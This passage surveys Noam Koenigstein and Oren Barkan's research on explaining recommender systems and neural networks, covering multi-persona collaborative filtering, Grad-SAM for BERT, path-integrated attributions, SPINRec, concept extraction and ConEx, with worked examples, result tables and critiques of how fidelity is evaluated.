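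Ben-Elazar and Koenigstein wrote that focus groups and experts received the system well, but they gave no figures and had yet to run an online experiment. The sentences could also be persuasive without being accurate. The recommender might have chosen a stealth game because it was popular, and the program would still give the same reason. They acknowledged this and called their approach a "black box" method, which justifies a recommendation only indirectly.

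### Several tastes for one user

Six years later, Koenigstein and Barkan built the explanation into the recommender itself. When a single vector represents all of a user's interests and both a horror film and a comedy score highly, it's hard to tell which interest led to which suggestion. In *Explainable Recommendations via Attentive Multi-Persona Collaborative Filtering*, Barkan, Fuchs and colleagues (2020) gave each user several vectors, which they called personas.

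For each candidate item, the model first calculates how relevant each persona is, as a number s_k. It turns these numbers into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

a_k = exp(s_k) / Σₘ exp(s_m)

It then averages the personas using these weights, takes the inner product of that average and the item's vector, and adds a bias for the item. If a horror persona has relevance 2 for a film and a musicals persona has 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the model scores the film mainly on the user's taste for horror. During training, an extra term pushes the weights towards a single persona for items the user chose and spreads them evenly for random items. Without this term, the personas might all learn the same mixture of tastes.

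Using personas lost little or no accuracy. On a dataset of a million film ratings, the two-persona version placed the user's last film in its top ten for 73.6% of users, compared with 73.4% for the best compared method. The versions with three and four personas scored slightly below that method. Personas more noticeably improved how well the recommendations matched the mix of a user's interests. On a smaller film dataset, the gap between the tastes in a user's history and those in the recommendations was about 12% smaller with four personas than with the best compared method.

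The explanations for one randomly chosen user drew on four personas. One recommended horror films such as *Candyman*, another older films such as *Roman Holiday* and *My Fair Lady*, and a third popular films such as *Braveheart*. The fourth largely duplicated the second, presumably because this user didn't have four distinct tastes. The personas have no names, so a shop would need a way to describe them to customers.

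Unlike the 2014 tags, the personas are used to calculate the score. But the persona with the largest attention weight doesn't always add the most to it. Suppose two personas have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their inner products with the film are 1 and 3. The first adds 0.6 to the score and the second adds 1.2. Because the model sums these amounts, anyone can calculate each persona's exact contribution. The item's bias is a separate amount, and when a film is recommended mainly for its popularity, no persona explains the recommendation.

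### Attention and gradients in Grad-SAM

This calculation isn't available for a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. A transformer breaks a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each of its many layers, it uses attention to set how much information each token takes from the others. BERT, the language model that Barkan and Koenigstein studied with five co-authors, has 12 layers with 12 sets of attention weights each, or 144 sets in all.

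Researchers had often read these weights as explanations, assuming that a token with a lot of attention must have mattered. Critics objected that the weights do not necessarily show what the model used. They record how information moves between tokens, but a later layer may discard that information or use it in a way that makes the final answer less likely.

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, responded by combining each attention weight with its gradient, which measures how much the model's output would rise if that weight rose slightly. The calculation has four steps:

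1. Run the text through BERT and record all the attention weights.
2. Calculate the gradient of the output with respect to each weight.
3. Replace negative gradients with zero and multiply each weight by its gradient.
4. For each token, average the products over all the attention it receives, in every set and layer.

In a film review, suppose "the" receives an attention weight of 0.6 with a gradient of 0, and "dull" receives 0.3 with a gradient of 2. "The" scores 0 and "dull" scores 0.6, although "the" received twice as much attention. The result is an attribution for each token. The method drops negative gradients because BERT has many weights near zero with negative gradients, which together could cancel out the few weights that matter.

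To test Grad-SAM, they kept only the 30% of tokens that it ranked highest in each film review and hid the rest. BERT then classified the review as positive or negative from the remaining tokens. Its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification, was 0.957 on the full reviews and 0.949 on the tokens chosen by Grad-SAM, but only 0.837 on those chosen by attention weights alone.

These figures support the critics, since attention by itself was a poor guide. Most of the useful information was in the gradients. Positive gradients alone scored 0.946, and adding the attention weights raised the score by only 0.003. The gain was larger for news articles, where the score rose from 0.911 to 0.921.

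Barkan and colleagues also ran a counterfactual test, removing the inputs an explanation names and measuring how the output changes. Hiding the top 20% of tokens in short film reviews lowered BERT's performance by 0.195 when Grad-SAM ranked the tokens and by 0.113 when attention alone did. They concluded that Grad-SAM outperformed the other methods, but on news articles, a method that uses only the attention linked to BERT's special classification token caused a larger drop, 0.177 against 0.14 for Grad-SAM.

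Gradients don't fully answer the objection either, because Grad-SAM still leaves out the content that attention moves from one token to another. The survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) describes a later method, AttCAT, that combines attention and gradients with the features themselves to correct this weakness in earlier approaches. The survey also describes Grad-SAM as suitable for images, although the Grad-SAM paper demonstrated it on text.

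Koenigstein and Barkan published *GAM*, on explaining visual similarity and classification, in 2021. In 2022 they published a paper with Itzik Malkiel and others on interpreting text similarity computed with BERT. Judging by the titles in dblp, explanation was the subject of only four of the 17 papers they published together from 2020 to 2022.

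## Explaining models as the main line of work, 2023–2026

Since 2023, Koenigstein has worked mainly on explaining models. The table below counts papers, excluding preprints, that are mainly about ways to explain or interpret models or to test such explanations. The figures up to 2024 are based on titles in dblp. Those for 2025 and 2026 are minimum counts, based on recent papers, their reference lists and the website of Yehonatan Elisha, a doctoral student whom Koenigstein and Barkan advise.

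| Year | Explainability papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | 4 |
| 2015–2019 | 0 | 12 |
| 2020 | 1 | 7 |
| 2021 | 2 | 7 |
| 2022 | 1 | 3 |
| 2023 | 4 | 8 |
| 2024 | 5 | 9 |
| 2025 | at least 4 | – |
| 2026 | at least 5 | – |

Elisha co-authored 16 of the 18 papers since 2023. The first were mostly about image classifiers, and three of the five from 2024 were about language models.

The DELTA Lab says on its website that it does this work because people who use AI in fields such as healthcare, finance and law need to be able to trust and check its results, and because explanations can help them find biases, mistakes and injustices. The website does not discuss larger risks from advanced systems.

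### Adding up gradients along a path

Much of the work builds on path integration, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. Like Grad-SAM, it uses gradients, but a single gradient can be misleading. Once an input has had its full effect, changing it slightly makes almost no difference, so its gradient is close to zero even if the input determined the outcome.

Path integration avoids this by starting from a reference input, called the baseline, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the gradients on the way. The attribution of feature i is

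mᵢ = (xᵢ − zᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (z + t(x − z)) dt

where f is the model's output, x is the real input, z is the baseline and t runs from 0 to 1 along the path.

For example, the two-feature model f(a, b) = 2a − a² + 0.5b outputs 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1.5 at the real input (1, 1). At the real input, the gradient is 0 for a and 0.5 for b, which suggests that only b matters. Along the path, however, the gradient for a falls steadily from 2 to 0 and averages 1. Path integration therefore attributes 1 to a and 0.5 to b.

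The two attributions add up to 1.5, the whole change in the output. Attributions add up this way for any smooth model, so they always explain the difference between an input and a particular baseline, and a different baseline can give a different explanation.

For an image, the attributions form a saliency map, a heat map over the pixels. In 2023, Barkan, Elisha, Koenigstein and two colleagues presented *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* at ICCV, a leading computer-vision conference. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as integrating over several of the network's internal layers as well as the input. The integrals are nested, so two paths of ten steps each would take about a hundred gradient calculations, compared with ten for a single path.

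The group later compared this method with ordinary path integration in *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026). One test reveals an image's pixels in order of attribution and averages the classifier's confidence as they appear. On ImageNet photographs, the iterated method scored 58.0 and the ordinary one 49.1. When the test deleted pixels instead, so that lower was better, they scored 9.5 and 11.5.

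### SPINRec and the choice of a baseline

The group brought path integration to recommender systems with SPINRec. Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2026) presented it in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* at AAAI, a large general AI conference. The input is a user's history, a list with a 1 for each item the user has chosen and a 0 for every other item. The obvious baseline is a user with no history, whose list is all zeros.

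This baseline works badly because the user's actual history is also nearly all zeros. For an item the user never chose, xᵢ − zᵢ = 0, so its attribution is zero whatever the gradient, even though modern recommenders also learn from which items are missing from the history.

Suppose a recommender scores a film as 0.4 + 0.5a − 0.3b, where a and b are 1 or 0 depending on whether the user has watched films A and B. A user who has watched only A gets a score of 0.9. With the all-zero baseline, A gets an attribution of 0.5 and B gets 0. If the baseline is instead a user who has watched only B, with a score of 0.1, A still gets 0.5, but B gets (0 − 1) × (−0.3) = 0.3, because not having watched B raises the first user's score relative to the second's.

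SPINRec therefore uses real users as baselines:

1. It draws several histories at random from the data. Gains levelled off at about ten.
2. It integrates from each of these histories to the user's own, which gives one explanation per baseline.
3. It scores each explanation for fidelity, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model used.
4. It keeps the explanation with the highest score.

With a real baseline, xᵢ − zᵢ is again zero if both users have watched *Star Wars*, so the film gets no credit even if it was the main reason for the recommendation. Drawing several baseline users makes it more likely that at least one hasn't seen it.

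### Results on MovieLens

The main measure, POS@5, is a counterfactual test. It removes items from the user's history step by step, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and checks after each step whether the recommended item is still in the top five. The score is the share of steps at which it is still there. If the item stays in the top five for the first two of ten steps and then drops out for good, the score is 0.2. A lower score is better, because a good explanation ranks the items that the recommendation depends on highest.

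Barkan and colleagues ran the test on MovieLens, a set of a million film ratings, and on the Yahoo! Music data that Koenigstein had helped to release. They used three recommenders. One was matrix factorization, another was a variational autoencoder, which compresses a user's whole history and reconstructs it with predictions filled in, and the third was neural collaborative filtering, which adds a neural network to matrix factorization. The MovieLens scores were:

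| Method | Matrix factorization | Variational autoencoder | Neural collaborative filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPINRec | 0.410 | 0.189 | 0.185 |
| Plain path integration | 0.418 | 0.236 | 0.211 |
| FIA | 0.432 | 0.234 | 0.215 |
| LXR | 0.457 | 0.348 | 0.249 |
| LIME-RS | 0.644 | 0.502 | 0.291 |

FIA estimates the influence of each item in the history, LXR is the group's own method from 2024, and LIME-RS fits a simple linear model to the recommender's responses to altered histories.

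SPINRec scored 20% lower than plain path integration with the autoencoder, but only 2% lower with matrix factorization. This matrix factorization model calculates a user's vector directly from that user's history. If it does so by a weighted sum, the gradient hardly changes along the path, and the starting point matters little.

The scores are also of little use for judging short explanations. With the autoencoder, removing the two items SPINRec ranked highest left the recommended film in the top five 90% of the time, and removing four left it there 69% of the time. With matrix factorization, removing four left it there 91% of the time. A sentence naming two or three films would therefore seldom fully explain a recommendation.

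### Choosing explanations by their score

An obvious objection to these results is that SPINRec keeps whichever explanation has the highest fidelity score and is then judged by fidelity scores. The paper describes the score used for selection only as "a fidelity metric", but calculating it involves altering the history and checking the recommender's response, as the tests do. The group presented *BEE: Metric-Adapted Explanations via Baseline Exploration-Exploitation* at AAAI in 2025, and its title suggests that it also fitted explanations to a metric.

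Selecting the best explanation is a legitimate part of the method, because the program can do it for any user without knowing the right answer, and the explanation it keeps does better on the test. But SPINRec gets about ten attempts and plain path integration gets one, so comparing them can't separate the benefit of realistic baselines from the benefit of picking the best of ten. A fairer test would use one randomly chosen user as the baseline, or average the ten explanations. Barkan and colleagues mention averaging as an option, but their results tables don't include it.

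There is another reason to suspect that selection accounts for some of the gain. The paper's explanation is that missing items can now receive attributions, but POS@5 removes only items the user has chosen, so it never tests those attributions. Real baselines could still help indirectly, because the gradients are measured at more realistic histories.

One remedy is to judge the method by a different kind of measure, such as infidelity, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes from earlier work by Yeh and others. Infidelity uses the attributions to predict how far the model's score will fall when an input changes, then averages the squared error of those predictions. Multiplying every attribution by ten would leave POS@5 unchanged, because the items would keep their order, but it would make the predictions badly wrong. SPINRec's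 tests did not include infidelity.

The closest independent check concerns LXR, which is open to the same objection because it trains a small network to score well when items are removed. In *From Top-1 to Top-K*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), at universities in Hanoi and Delft, re-implemented eleven explanation methods but did not test SPINRec. They tuned the methods for the removal scores, which gave the other methods some of LXR's advantage.

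LXR still came first. With matrix factorization on MovieLens, it scored 0.153 on their version of POS@5, against 0.166 for LIME-RS, 0.209 for ACCENT (another influence-based method) and 0.218 for SHAP. These four methods finished in the same order in the SPINRec paper. The scores aren't comparable because the two studies set up the test differently, but LXR's lead over LIME-RS was much smaller here, at 8% compared with 29% in the SPINRec paper.

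Nguyen and colleagues also tested each method by removing a specific set of items it selected. Removing LXR's sets pushed the recommended film out of the top five in 76% of cases, but the sets contained 11 films on average. ACCENT's sets contained about one film and succeeded in only 15% of cases. The researchers attribute the size of LXR's sets partly to their own fixed cut-off, which included every item with an importance above 0.5. Their study supports the group's earlier claims about LXR's fidelity, but not the claim that SPINRec is even better.

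### Fidelity and persuasion

Koenigstein gave his own view in *Without Fidelity, Explanations Are Just Stories: Rethinking Evaluation in Explainable Recommender Systems*, a paper he wrote alone and posted on the preprint site SSRN in September 2025. He and his co-authors cite it in the SPINRec paper for the claim that an explanation can seem plausible without revealing the model's true reasoning, and again when they criticize research on recommender systems for concentrating on whether explanations persuade or satisfy users.

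His 2014 poster on explaining recommendations by tags falls short of this standard because its explanations gave a reason that the recommender might not have used. The standard also fits the lab's stated aims, since an explanation can expose a model's bias only if it reflects that model.

The group also identified three faults in the fidelity tests its field adapted from computer vision (Baklanov, Bogina and colleagues, 2025, *Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations*). The tests mix items that support a recommendation with items that count against it. They average over the user's whole history, although a useful explanation is short. They also remove a fixed percentage of items at each step, so a 10% step removes two films from a user with 20 and twenty from a user with 200. The refined tests remove a fixed number of items instead, and the results for two and four removed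 items come from these tests.

Jackson Eshbaugh of Lafayette College raises a different criticism in *Faithful to What?* (2025), which studied simple models trained to imitate a neural network that predicts numerical values. Some of them imitated the network closely but missed whatever made it more accurate than simpler models. In several cases they predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. An explanation can thus be faithful to a model and still reveal little about the patterns in the world that the model has learned.

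This is consistent with Koenigstein's title, which describes fidelity as necessary but not sufficient. Eshbaugh measured fidelity as agreement between two models rather than by removing inputs, but the point also applies to recommendations. A faithful explanation of a poor recommender describes the recommender's mistakes, which helps an engineer more than a customer deciding whether to watch a film.

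An explanation must also answer the question the user has in mind. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* distinguishes three questions about a photograph labelled "husky": why the classifier chose that label, why it chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", and why it classified the image as a dog at all. Fur texture might answer the second question but be irrelevant to the third. Most existing tests cover only the first kind of question, so Elisha and colleagues proposed four new tests. One removes the highlighted pixels and measures the gap between the probabilities of the two labels.

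*Why This, Not That?* (Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues, 2026), which Koenigstein co-wrote with three others, addressed the same kind of question about recommendations. It extended LXR to find the items in a user's history that caused one film to be ranked above another. In an example with an invented user, the system ranked *Alien* above *Braveheart*, and removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from the history reversed the order.

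Most real cases were less neat. With matrix factorization on MovieLens, the method reversed the order for 80% of users, and the successful reversals took 24 films on average. Many explanations also relied on very popular items. When the authors trained the method without the most popular 15%, the share of users for whom it could find an explanation fell from 87% to 24% on the Yahoo! Music data. They doubt that users would find it helpful to learn that their recommendations would differ if they had never seen *Titanic*, and they plan a user study of what makes sense to people.

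### Concepts that people can name

Users shown lists of films or heat maps must work out for themselves what the highlighted items have in common. Two papers from this period describe attempts to name these shared features. The first, *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (Arviv, Elisha and colleagues, 2026), looks for concepts in the vectors that a recommender learns. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector as a set of neurons, most of them inactive, and then reconstructs the vector from them. Researchers had already used such networks to find concepts in language models.

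A recommender needs something more, because its predictions depend on how a user's vector and an item's vector combine. A small error in both could change the ranking. Arviv and colleagues therefore passed the reconstructed vectors through the original recommender, which they left unchanged, and trained the autoencoder to minimize

α × (error in the vectors) + β × (error in the predicted scores) + (penalty for active neurons)

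They asked the language model GPT-4.5 to name each neuron from the items that activated it most, and checked the names against the genres in the data. For matrix factorization on MovieLens, the 50 films that most activated the comedy neuron were all comedies, and the horror and science-fiction neurons matched their genres equally closely. For the crime neuron, only 52% of the films were crime films. Another neuron responded to popularity, which the recommender had learned alongside genre.

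The stated limitation is a trade-off between fidelity and clarity. Raising β made the reconstructed recommendations more like the originals, but it also activated more neurons at once, which made them harder to interpret. The neurons were clearest at moderate values of β.

The neurons can also be used to change recommendations. Arviv and colleagues moved Bob Dylan up the recommendation lists of users who mostly listened to metal, pop or electronic music by strengthening one neuron in his vector. They present this as a way to promote an artist to new audiences. The same method would let a company push an item at people who have shown no interest in it, so whether it helps users depends on who controls it.

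In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, who work in the same school at Tel Aviv University as Koenigstein, applied a similar method to 182,207 fashion products. They found neurons associated with women's products. Altering these neurons changed the balance of men's and women's items in the recommendations while leaving most of each list intact, which is some evidence that the neurons affect the output and do not merely correlate with it.

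The second paper, *ConEx*, was presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and deals with image classifiers. For each class, a language model proposes visible features, such as a yellow beak for a hornbill, and an image-segmentation program finds them in photographs. Elisha and colleagues then average the network's internal response to 100 image segments that show a feature and subtract its average response to 100 that don't. The difference is a direction inside the network that represents the feature. ConEx uses this direction to draw a heat map of where the network detects the feature, and weights the map by how far the classifier's confidence falls when that area is blacked out.

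In one study, 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and picked the matching concept from five candidates. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% and 34% for two earlier methods. They could choose up to three candidates, so guessing could succeed more than one time in five. Participants could recognize the concepts, but the study did not test whether the explanations helped them predict what the classifier would do.

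ConEx also did best on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images from which researchers can cleanly remove a beak or a wing. It scored 0.64 for correctness, which measures how well the importance an explanation gives each part matches the effect of removing it. The next best method scored 0.61. A score of 0.5 means no relation, and 0.64 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28, so even the best of these explanations was a rough guide to which parts affected the classifier's output.

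According to the paper, ConEx depends on the segmentation program and runs more slowly than simpler saliency methods. It also can't yet draw heat maps for transformers that classify images, and can only report which concepts matter to a class as a whole.
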